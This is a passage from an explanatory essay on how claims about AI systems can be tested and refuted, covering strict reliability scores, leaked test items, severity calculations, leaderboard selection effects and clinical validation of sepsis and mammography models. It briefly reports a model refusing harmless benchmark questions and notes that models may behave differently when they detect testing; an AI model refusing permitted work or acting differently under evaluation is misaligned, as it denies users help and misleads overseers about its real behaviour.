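| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 98.5% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind when every try had to be right. So the claim "always answers easy questions correctly" is false of every model in the table, even though all of them can answer easy questions.

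The right score depends on the job. A designer who asks for 16 slogans and picks the best needs only one success, but a company that sends tenants letters without anybody reading them first needs a score much closer to the strict rule. The company should also look at results for its own kind of input. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and on text-only questions the top nine models scored between 83% and 97% by the strict rule.

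Kelly's team kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how models do on everyday questions. The team also didn't hold people to the same standard. Volunteers had one try at each of the original questions in each family, and got 91% right. If their mistakes were independent, people that accurate would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The models' mistakes aren't independent. GPT-6.2 Astra was right on 97.8% of tries, which would give it about 70% by the strict rule if its mistakes were independent. It scored 92.4% because its mistakes were mostly on a few questions that it got wrong repeatedly. Such mistakes are easier to plan around than random ones, since a company that finds them can give those questions to a person.

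How testers count refusals also affects the score. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes declined to answer these harmless questions, and Kelly's team counted each refusal as a failure. If they had counted its refusals and unfinished answers as correct, its strict score would have been 67.4%. Either choice is defensible if the testers make it before they see the results.

### Leaked test items

Every score so far rests on the auxiliary assumption that the answers weren't in the training data. Sceptics often reject this assumption after a good score, but defenders can also reject it to dismiss a rival's success. When the defenders' own model does worse on new questions, they can say that the new questions are harder. Since companies seldom publish their training data, neither side can usually check whether the answers were in it.

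Researchers can look for signs of a leak. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which models had to fill in a missing answer option in multiple-choice questions. On benchmarks such as MMLU, a large collection of exam-style questions, the models succeeded more than half the time, which would be surprising if they had never seen the questions.

Writing fresh questions is a more direct check, but a drop in the score can have causes other than memorisation. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet in 2019 by following the original procedure, programs did 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, as Freiesleben and Zezulka recount. Recht's team attributed the drop to slight differences between the new photographs and the old. If the cause had been researchers tuning their programs to the old photographs for years, the newest programs should have lost at least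 as much as the older ones, but they lost less. The programs also kept nearly the same order, so the claim that one was better than another still held, although the exact scores had changed.

Questions in an invented language are almost certainly new. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) describes tasks of this kind that were difficult for models with high scores on established benchmarks. It says the tasks may require a different ability, but finds it more plausible that some of the benchmarks don't measure what their designers claim. The difficulty alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Trying the same tasks in a real language would help, because it would show how much of the difficulty came from the unfamiliar words.

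Private questions remain a valid test for longer. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their questions and kept 432 private. Models ranked in almost exactly the same order on the published questions as on the full set, so if a future model does much better on the published questions than expected from its private score, a leak is a likely explanation. Even private questions can leak, though, because testing a company's model usually means sending them to the company.

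Critics and defenders could avoid most of this argument by agreeing on a test first. They might write 100 new questions, have people confirm that these are no harder than the old ones, and agree how large a drop in score would count as a sign of memorisation. After that, it is an ad hoc rescue if a critic still cites a leak when the score holds steady, or if a defender calls the new questions too hard when it drops.

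### Whether human tests suit models

Sühr and colleagues object to any testing of models with instruments made for people. A heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm would show zero, but nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. Designers of intelligence and personality tests choose and adjust the questions using the answers of a particular human population, so nothing guarantees that a model's score means the same thing as a person's.

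Psychologists can check this. In a simple version of their theory, a person's answer to question *i* is

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where ξ is the trait, such as extraversion, λᵢ is how strongly the answer reflects it, αᵢ is a fixed starting level and εᵢ is noise. A test has measurement invariance if people with the same level of the trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. If researchers estimate these numbers from a model's answers and they differ clearly from the human ones, either the test is faulty or the trait is different in models, if they have it at all. In either case, the researchers shouldn't compare the scores.

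Sühr's team describes a test that a claim could hardly fail. Some researchers have concluded that a model has a human-like personality because its average scores resemble people's. Human averages are often near the middle of a 1 to 5 scale. Personality tests also include reversed questions, so agreeing with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet" cancels out. A model that gave the same answer to every question would therefore also score near the middle, and its averages would resemble people's.

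The objection is much stronger against claims about traits than against claims about tasks. A model that passes a bar exam has shown that it can answer bar-exam questions, whatever the exam measures in people. It hasn't shown that it can do everything a person with the same mark can do, because people with that mark tend to have other abilities that the exam doesn't test. Freiesleben defends starting from human theories, arguing that users will take "reasoning" in its human sense whether researchers like it or not. If so, researchers who use the word should test for what users expect, and pick another word if the model lacks it. The lease claim avoids this problem because "misses the termination clause in fewer than 5% of documents" doesn't mention a trait.

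### Whether a benchmark assumes what it tests

Kalaitzidis (2026) argues in *The Evaluation Trap* that every benchmark, including one made specially for AI, already contains a theory of the ability it measures. For example, a designer who scores learning by how few attempts a system needs has assumed that learning is improvement at a set task. Engineers then build systems that need few attempts, people come to call that "learning", and the benchmark seems increasingly justified. This could happen even if every question were new, so it is a different problem from leaked test questions.

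Kalaitzidis proposes that researchers start by stating the ability and the theory behind it, then derive what a system would need in order to have it, and ask whether the test could distinguish such a system from one that succeeds in some simpler way. Under some theories, for example, learning requires a system to keep correcting itself through feedback from its surroundings. A model whose weights never change after training may adapt well enough to reach the target score quickly. In Kalaitzidis's view, the score can't show whether the model has that feedback loop.

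He is right that choosing a definition means choosing a theory. But designers can state their definition, and critics can propose a different one and build a rival test. If a model passes one test and fails the other, both sides learn something. Many users also don't need to know how the model produces its answers. A property company that wants its termination clauses found has little reason to care whether the assistant "really" reads, as long as it also handles leases unlike those in the test.

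Critics who demand the right mechanism could avoid refutation by calling every success an imitation of the real ability. Kalaitzidis guards against this by writing that his own framework should be rejected if ordinary benchmarks predict how systems behave in genuinely new situations at least as well as tests designed his way.

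## How much a passed test shows

Even a carefully designed benchmark contains only a sample of the cases people care about. The claim that the property company's assistant misses the termination clause in fewer than 5% of leases also covers leases not yet written, so no finite number of misses strictly contradicts it. An assistant with a true miss rate of 1% could, by extremely bad luck, miss the clause in 30 leases out of 200. If the claim covered only the leases in the company's archive, a lawyer could settle it by reading them all.

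Popper knew that statements about probability were a problem for his criterion. Physicists make them constantly, yet any run of bad results could be a rare stretch in a much longer series of good ones. He noticed that the same excuse could explain anything. Someone could deny that there is a law of gravity by saying that particles moving at random have just happened to behave as if there were one. He answered that scientists must decide to treat extremely improbable results as ruled out. An improbable result may still turn up once, but if scientists can reproduce it at will, they should count the probability estimate as false.

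A claim about a rate is falsifiable only if there is a rule for which results count against it. People need to agree on the rule before they see the results, because afterwards each side can pick the rule that suits it.

### Choosing a rejection rule

Suppose the assistant's true miss rate is exactly 5%, the lowest rate at which the claim is false. In a random sample of 200 leases, it would miss the clause in 10 on average, and it would miss 16 or more in only about 4% of such samples. If the company agrees to call the claim false at 16 or more misses, it will reject a true claim less than one time in twenty. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed the theory of such rules around 1930. Neyman saw them as guides to action that would seldom lead people wrong in the long run.

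Under this rule, 15 misses don't refute the claim, but they give little reason to buy the assistant. An assistant with a true miss rate of 6% would pass about 85% of the time. A cautious buyer could put the burden of proof on the supplier and accept the claim only if there are four misses or fewer. An assistant that misses exactly 5% would meet that standard in fewer than 3% of samples. But the stricter rule also rejects good assistants, since one with a true miss rate of 2% would pass only 63% of the time. Testing more leases makes both mistakes rarer but takes more of a lawyer's time, so the company has to weigh that cost against the cost of a missed clause.

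### Severity

A test with a fixed rule gives the same verdict on 16 misses as on 60. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) calls such tests too coarse for judging evidence. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, proposes measuring how severely a particular result has tested a claim. The severity is the probability that, if the claim were false, the test would have given a result less favourable to it than the one observed.

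Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who scores very high on a hard exam. The score is good evidence that she knows the material if a student who didn't know most of it would almost never score so high. The same score on an easy exam would be much weaker evidence.

For the lease claim, a less favourable result is a larger number of misses. If the assistant misses *x* clauses in *n* leases, the severity of the claim "the miss rate is below *p*" is

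P(more than *x* misses in *n* leases, if the true rate is *p*).

The calculation uses the boundary, here 5%, because that is the false value hardest to tell apart from a true one. Suppose the assistant misses 4 clauses in 200 leases. If its true rate were 5%, it would have missed more than four with a probability of about 0.97, so the claim has passed a severe test. If it misses 1 clause in 50 leases, the observed rate is still 2%, but the severity is only 0.72, because an assistant with a true rate of 5% would do at least that well more than a quarter of the time.

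The same results can also support weaker or stronger claims:

| Claim about the miss rate | Severity with 4 misses in 200 | Severity with 1 miss in 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | over 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Below 5% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Below 4% | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Below 3% | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Below 2% | 0.37 | 0.26 |

A supplier who advertises "only 2% missed" after either test quotes the observed rate correctly but has poor evidence that the true rate is below 2%. The small test supports a true rate below 10% about as well as the large one supports a true rate below 5%.

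In *Severe Testing*, Mayo (2019) draws a minimum requirement from this idea. A claim hasn't passed a severe test if people have done little or nothing that could have refuted it. For example, a user who has received a thousand answers from an assistant and checked none of them hasn't severely tested the claim that the assistant is reliable.

Severity depends on the whole procedure, including the marking. Suppose the lawyer who checks the 200 leases is tired and overlooks half of the assistant's misses. An assistant with a true miss rate of 5% would then appear to miss 2.5%, and the severity of the test, with four misses recorded, would drop from 0.97 to 0.56. The company could estimate the share of errors the lawyer overlooks by adding deliberate errors to the pile and counting how many the lawyer catches.

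Another check is the placebo test, which Coston describes as looking for an effect in a setting where it shouldn't appear, such as the years before a new law came into force. If researchers find the effect there, they have reason to doubt their main result. The company could delete the termination clause from 20 leases and run the assistant on them. If it reports a clause in most of them, its successes on the other leases are much weaker evidence that it can find the clause.

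*Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* cautions that if people always demand the same severity, say 0.95, the verdict may not settle as the sample grows. An assistant with a true miss rate of exactly 5% will reach that level in about 3% of tests with 200 leases, and still in about 5% of tests with 200,000. Demanding a higher severity from larger tests fixes this. For a company that can afford to test only a few hundred leases, the problem matters much less than the tired lawyer.

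### A test without failures

People often report that a system made no mistakes at all, which can sound like proof that it never will. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of one success is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that still fits a clean run reasonably well, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

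(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, and the claim that the rate lies below this limit has a severity of 0.95. After 300 clean trials, the limit is about 1%. Supporting a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. For the lease claim, 59 clean leases would be enough. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so a tester who wants to support "below 1%" needs roughly 470 trials instead of 300.

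The bound assumes that the trials are independent and that testers draw them at random from the conditions in which people will use the system. Leases are often not independent. Suppose the 300 leases come from 30 landlords, each of whom uses one template ten times. If the assistant handles every copy of a template the same way, the company has effectively run 30 trials, and the limit is about 10% instead of 1%. Running the same lease through the assistant ten times shows whether the answers vary, but it still tests only one lease.

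Breaking the second assumption can be worse, because no formula corrects for it. If the company tests only short leases, even 30,000 successes put no upper limit on the failure rate for long ones.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Some systems have to fail so rarely that 30,000 trials would be far too few to test them. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement that passenger aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Such a strict requirement is reasonable because, even when it is met, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

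A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini show what a shorter test would tell someone with no earlier opinion about the program. If it has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only a 0.1% chance of lasting a million. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the tester would first have to watch it run for a billion hours without failing.

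Fixing the faults that testing reveals improves reliability less and less as testing continues. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testing finds the faults that cause failures most often early, so those that remain seldom cause failures and are hard to find. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

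An engineer who finds that a beam holds ten tonnes can infer that it will hold five. Software doesn't allow the same inference, because a failure may depend on an odd combination of inputs rather than on how heavily the system is loaded. An assistant that handles a 45-page lease correctly may still make mistakes on a simple 12-page one.

Littlewood and Strigini also looked for other evidence that could fill the gap. A company's record with earlier products helps a little. If all ten of its earlier systems met their targets and the next one is similar, someone with no prior opinion should give the new system an 11/12 (92%) chance of meeting its target. Running two separately written programs side by side also helps, but the benefit is limited because both tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Using one AI model to check another could well have the same weakness. A mathematical proof applies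 to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Combining all these kinds of evidence improved the case only modestly.

Their argument is consistent with some software being highly reliable. Records from very many Bell telephone switches in use in the United States reportedly showed that they met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year. But nobody could have shown this by testing one switch before installing it. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but also recognises that it is very hard to demonstrate the highest levels of reliability this way.

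This matters when someone claims, based on a few thousand tests without a failure, that an AI model will never give dangerous help or that it can run a power station unattended. It isn't a concern for a company that wants a miss rate below 5%.

### Models that could have fitted anything

Popper distrusted theories that could explain every case, and a large neural network seems to have the same fault. It has so many adjustable weights that developers can often train it to reproduce almost any set of answers, including random ones. *Falsificationism and Statistical Learning Theory* (Corfield, Schölkopf and Vapnik, 2009) connects Popper's idea to the mathematics of this kind of flexibility.

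Suppose three points on a sheet of paper don't lie on one line, and each is labelled plus or minus. There are 2³ = 8 possible labellings. For each one, a straight line can separate the pluses from the minuses (if the labels are all the same, the line can pass beside the points). So no labelling of these points could contradict the claim that a straight line can separate them by label.

With four points the claim becomes risky. If the points are the corners of a square, with pluses at two opposite corners and minuses at the other two, no straight line separates the pluses from the minuses. This happens in two of the 16 possible labellings of a square, and a line can separate the other 14. Every other arrangement of four points also has labellings that no line can separate.

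The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, of a family of models is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way, for at least one arrangement of the points. For straight lines on paper, it is three. If a family has a low VC dimension and one of its members fits a large sample well, VC theory guarantees that the member will probably also fit new data from the same source well. The theory gives no such guarantee if the VC dimension is infinite.

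Popper had proposed a similar measure in the 1930s, but Corfield and colleagues found that it gives different answers. His measure was the largest number of observations that cannot refute a theory, whatever they turn out to be. No straight line can separate the pluses from the minus when three points in a row are labelled plus, minus, plus, so his measure is two for lines, not three. He also tended to treat a small number of adjustable parameters as a sign that a theory was easy to refute. But changing a single parameter of a sine wave, how fast it oscillates, is enough to fit every labelling of arbitrarily many suitably placed points. As *Statistical Learning Theory (2008)* explains, ease of refutation depends on a family's capacity to fit data, and the number of parameters can be a poor guide to that capacity.

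Corfield and colleagues charitably suggest that Popper and statisticians were interested in different activities. A statistician waits for data to arrive and estimates how often a model will be wrong, whereas Popper's scientist looks for the case that will break the theory. Both activities help with an AI system, but for different purposes. A lawyer who looks for confusing leases will find faults that a random sample misses, but the share of those leases that the assistant gets wrong is a poor guide to its ordinary miss rate.

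A test can refute a trained network, even one that could have fitted random labels. That flexibility belongs to the family of possible networks before training. Once the developers have fixed the weights, they have a single network, which gives definite answers about leases that were not in its training data. Its score on the held-out data is stronger evidence than its score on the training data, where it may have memorised the answers. A network that had learned random yes-or-no labels could only guess on new cases, and its chance of making four mistakes or fewer in 200 would be less than 1 in 10⁵².

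The calculations of severity and the 3/*n* limit therefore apply to a trained network with a billion weights as well as to one with ten. They require only that nobody used the test cases to build or choose the network. Mayo makes a similar point about scientific theories in the chapter *Taboos of Induction and Falsification (2020)*. Astronomers knew about Mercury's odd orbit long before Einstein explained it, yet the orbit was strong evidence for his theory. Evidence doesn't have to be newer than the claim, so old leases can make a good test if they had no influence on the assistant.

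Popper held that surviving severe tests shows only how a theory has performed in the past and gives no reason to rely on it. Corfield and colleagues find this odd, because people rely on astronomers' predictions of the next eclipse, and not out of blind faith. The company also needs to know about next month's leases. Mayo and Spanos can offer more than Popper here, because they judge a test by how often it would lead people to a wrong conclusion.

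### Reporting the best of many tries

A supplier can choose among models after seeing their test results. Suppose the supplier has ten versions of the assistant, each with a true miss rate of exactly 5%, and tests each on its own random sample of 200 leases. The chance that at least one version misses four clauses or fewer is about 24%. With 27 versions it is about 52%. If the supplier tests 27 versions and publishes only the best result, a buyer who doesn't know about the others will calculate a severity of 0.97, when the true figure is about 0.48.

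Mayo treats selective reporting as a central problem. According to a Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2018 book, *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing*, she thinks it makes false claims easy to support with methods that have low error rates on paper. The error rate calculation has to include what the testers would have reported if the results had been different.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of their models in private and withdraw scores they didn't like. In a single month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 versions in private testing. There was also no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public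 could use.

Private testing also let companies learn what visitors ask. Singh's team estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. In an experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, and its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. That doesn't show the model had become better at anything else.

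The team discloses that many of its members work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. Readers don't have to trust the team to accept its complaint about withdrawn scores, since choosing the best of several noisy scores raises the expected result for any company that does it. The size of the increase is harder to estimate, because versions of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 27 versions give a company fewer than 27 independent chances at a high score.

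An outsider usually can't find out how many versions of a model a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many it could have tried before its lead over a rival stopped being good evidence, under different assumptions about how alike the versions are. In their examples, 27 related versions require the same winning margin as 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

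The similarity between versions of a model is easy to misjudge. In one family of models that Yang and Chen trained, the versions' results had a correlation of 0.90 over all the questions, but only 0.46 for the leaderboard's average score. The leaderboard gives each benchmark equal weight, and small benchmarks have noisier scores. The 1,319 school mathematics problems in GSM8K therefore produced 91% of the chance variation in the average, and the versions agreed much less on those problems. The correlation for the average rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole subjects, rather than single questions, as the units of the sample for MMLU, the other benchmark.

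They then examined 394 claims, from a public leaderboard for open models, that a model was better than the one ranked just below it. For 391 of these claims, the lead was too small to be good evidence even if the company had tried only one version. The typical lead was 0.17 standard errors, while the usual threshold is about 1.64. The claim for the third-place model passed the ordinary test, but would fail if the company had tried three or more versions. Neighbours in a long ranking are bound to be close, but the model at the top may still be clearly better than the one in fiftieth place.

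Trying many versions is a sensible way to develop a product. The supplier can test 27 assistants, pick the best, and then run that one on 200 fresh leases. If it misses four, the severity is 0.97 again, because nobody used those leases to choose it. For the leaderboard, Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score permanently and limiting each company to perhaps three private versions at a time.

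Developers can weaken a test without hiding anything. If they run the same 200 leases every week and keep whatever changes raised the score, some of the changes they keep will just have been lucky on those leases. Yang and Chen's method doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the company had a fixed set of versions before seeing any results. Adding leases until the score looks good has a similar effect. A company with 12 misses in 200 may reasonably want to test more leases, but it should decide how many before it continues.

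### Advance registration

Testers can prevent such choices by registering the test in advance. They publish the claim, the number of cases, the scoring and the rejection rule before they collect any results, much as Benson's team did with its expected complication rates. Readers can then compare the report with the plan. For an AI system, the plan should also include the version being tested and the number of other versions the developers have already tried on the same data.

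Rubin (2025) argues that registering a test plan in advance does less for severity than its supporters think. In Rubin's view, it adds nothing to severity as Popper understands it. Severity as Mayo understands it depends on error rates, and if testers may depart from the plan, the departures raise the chance of a false positive by an unknown amount. Suppose the company registers a test of 200 leases and later drops 12 because the scans are poor. If the lawyer decided which scans were poor after seeing which clauses the assistant had missed, nobody can calculate how severe the test on the other 188 was.

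Rubin is right about that calculation, but a reader who has the plan at least knows that 12 leases are missing. The company can also limit the damage by having someone judge the scans before the assistant reads them, or by reporting the result with the 12 included. If the claim still passes with all 12 counted as misses, leaving them out did not affect whether it passed. Registration works best when the plan includes rules for likely accidents, which is another reason to run a small trial first.

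### A place to publish refutations

Registration covers what testers do before a result, but other people also have to check the result afterwards and publish what they find. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that machine learning does this badly. Its main conferences accept thousands of papers after a few weeks of review, and one of them, NeurIPS, received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. The conferences generally have no official way to correct a paper later and can't compel anyone to withdraw it.

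Corrections then appear where few people see them. Schaeffer's team describe a new training method that seemed to beat a standard one because its inventors had set up the standard one poorly. The researcher who discovered this reported it only on Twitter, saying that the field wouldn't value a paper about it. A paper on a method called Doc2Vec has nearly 14,000 citations, although its second author has said publicly that the first author's results weren't reproducible. If successes appear in conference papers and failures in scattered posts, someone who reads only the papers will overestimate how well methods have survived testing.

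Schaeffer and colleagues propose a "Refutations and Critiques" track at the big conferences, with its own review standards and a link from each critique to the paper it criticises. The original authors could respond. The track would also accept papers that criticise a misleading conclusion rather than report a failed replication.

They give the example of InstaHide, a method for protecting private data. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini complained that it "does not make falsifiable claims" because its inventors called it private without defining privacy. As a result, nobody could write a paper showing that they had broken it. A refutations track can't publish a refutation of such a claim until somebody defines its terms, though it could publish the complaint.

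Schaeffer and colleagues admit that much of the evidence for the proposed refutations track is anecdotal, and that a refutation can be wrong. One team that criticised a defence against manipulated images later found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Refutations would therefore need the same scrutiny as the papers they correct. Selection is also a risk, because researchers who hope to publish a refutation may try many attacks on a paper and report only the one that worked. They should report how many attacks they tried, unless the paper claims that no attack works.

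### The Bayesian objection

Many statisticians and philosophers think that severity leaves out an important factor, how plausible the claim was before the test. These Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, start with a probability for the claim and revise it as evidence arrives.

The lease example illustrates their objection. Suppose a company is choosing among 100 assistants, of which two miss 1% of clauses and the other 98 miss exactly 5%. It tests each on 200 leases and accepts any with four misses or fewer. On average, 1.9 of the two good assistants will pass, and so will 2.6 of the other 98. More than half of the assistants that pass therefore miss 5% of clauses, although the claim "below 5%" has a severity of at least 0.97 for every one that passes. A buyer who reads 0.97 as the probability that the claim is true will greatly overestimate that probability.

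Mayo would agree that the buyer is wrong. In Mayo and Spanos's words, severity measures "how well probed" a claim is, not "how probable". A claim can be probable without anyone having tested it, as when a supplier's good name makes a new product seem likely to work. Mayo and Spanos also point out that a Bayesian calculation needs a starting probability for every rival hypothesis. People often have no good source for these numbers, and the standard ways of choosing them neutrally have problems too.

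This reply works when the starting probabilities are guesses. An enthusiast who begins 99% sure that a model is reliable and a sceptic who begins 1% sure will draw opposite conclusions from the same four misses. They can still agree on the severity, so severity is the more useful number to publish. But sometimes the starting probability comes from counting, as in the market of 100 assistants, and a buyer who knows that 98 of them are inadequate would be foolish to ignore that.

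Littlewood and Strigini, who prefer the Bayesian method, found that a thousand hours of testing adds almost nothing to the case that a system has even odds of running a million hours without failure. To reach that conclusion after so short a test, someone essentially has to believe it before starting. The two researchers insisted that such strong beliefs need a scientific basis, and doubted that software developers usually had one.

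When the company can do more testing, the two approaches soon lead to the same decision. If it gives every assistant that passed another 200 fresh leases and applies the same rule, on average 1.8 of the two good assistants and fewer than 0.1 of the 98 others will pass both tests. About 96% of the remaining assistants will then be good ones.

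## Testing systems in actual use

Two good results, each on 200 leases, show how one version of an assistant performed while a lawyer marked its answers. The property company will use it on other leases, probably with nobody marking its answers. Most claims that people care about concern this later use.

### How use differs from a test

The inputs may change, for example when the company buys shops in Quebec whose leases are in French. The supplier may update the model or rewrite its instructions overnight. Staff may act on the output in ways nobody planned, for example if the supplier meant the assistant for a first look but paralegals start pasting "no termination clause found" straight into letters. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

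If the assistant reports a clause that isn't there, someone turns to the page and notices. If it misses a clause, the mistake leaves no record, and everybody carries on as before, perhaps for years. Because staff see only the first kind of error, they may come to think the assistant makes fewer mistakes than it does.

People behave differently in tests too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* used 758 mammograms (breast X-rays), half of them from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, radiologists had caught 61% of these cancers and correctly cleared 98% of the women without cancer. When radiologists read the same images in the study, they caught 81% of the cancers but cleared only 67% of the other women, a rate that would soon overwhelm a real clinic with recalls. The radiologists were probably readier to suspect cancer because it was far more common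 in the study than in real screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has it.

With help from AI, the radiologists in the study caught fewer of the cancers (75%) and cleared more of the healthy women (86%). The developers had calibrated the software to perform like radiologists in ordinary screening, so it may have pulled those in the study back towards their usual habits. A large trial in real screening found that AI made radiologists better at finding cancers, the opposite of what the study's detection rate alone would suggest.

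Tests are closer to actual use when the tasks are realistic. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks tend to contain tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch AI therefore gave models its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. That is a better guide to how models perform at office work than a benchmark score, but it doesn't show what happens when colleagues act on the output without grading it.

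### An alarm for sepsis

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score is high. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually grade such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores with outcomes in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63.

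The model raised an alert in 18% of the stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. It did better than chance, since random alerts in 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases, but only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it caught. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

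This kind of study, called external validation, tests the claim that a model works about as well elsewhere as it did for its developer. An AUC far below the developer's range counts against that claim. Epic disputed the result, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The researchers thought Epic had made no error of analysis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, they said Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which they considered too imprecise to be meaningful to patients.

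The definition of sepsis is an auxiliary assumption, and researchers can check how much it matters by applying one definition in several places. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) applied one definition to 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The study mainly examined the second version of Epic's model, which Epic released in 2022 and which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. The researchers also kept the first version running silently.

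| Version of the model | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by outside researchers |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 at Michigan (2021 study); 0.65–0.84 in four health systems (2026 study) |
| Second (2022) | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 in four health systems (2026 study) |

Under the same definition, the first version did as well at one health system as Epic had reported, and almost as badly at another as it had in the Michigan study. The definition therefore can't fully explain the difference in results. Performance depends heavily on the hospital, so one published figure, good or bad, is a weak guide to how the system will perform at the next one.

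The second version held up in the outside check, but the results support a narrower claim than "it works". Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would begin within 12 hours. The alert threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 in one health system and 37 in another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or get too many alerts. The researchers also followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, which left out 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan.

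A tool in use can also affect the outcomes it predicts. The 2026 study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert may prompt those orders and so help make its own prediction come true. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version came into use, which is reassuring, but they did not test whether the new version saves lives.

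Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version in August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have checked it locally and found that it worked, which is possible given the 0.84 result. But hospitals often install such tools without checking them locally, and those that did so couldn't know which of the published figures applied to them.

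### A trial of breast screening

External validation compares a model's predictions with what happened to patients. It can't show whether the patients were better off because the hospital had the model. To find that out, researchers need a similar group of patients treated without the model, and the surest way to get one is to assign patients at random.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that in many screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently and may then confer. Almost all the images are normal, and radiologists are in short supply. A Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to a procedure that used AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*,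 the software sent low- and intermediate-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and also gave the radiologists advice on the images. The trial tested the claim that this procedure could replace standard double reading without missing more cancers.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers and colleagues reported that radiologists with AI caught 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for double reading, with no more false alarms. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance.

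Interval cancers are nevertheless the better test of the claim. These are cancers that appear between screenings, either because screening missed them or because they grew very quickly afterwards, so a procedure that misses a larger number of dangerous cancers should lead to more of them. The detection rate can rise even when the number of interval cancers stays the same. Suppose screening finds 80 cancers and another 20 appear before the next appointment, a detection rate of 80%. If new software also finds 20 tumours that grow too slowly to ever cause harm, the rate rises to 100 out of 120, or 83%, but the same 20 women still fall ill.

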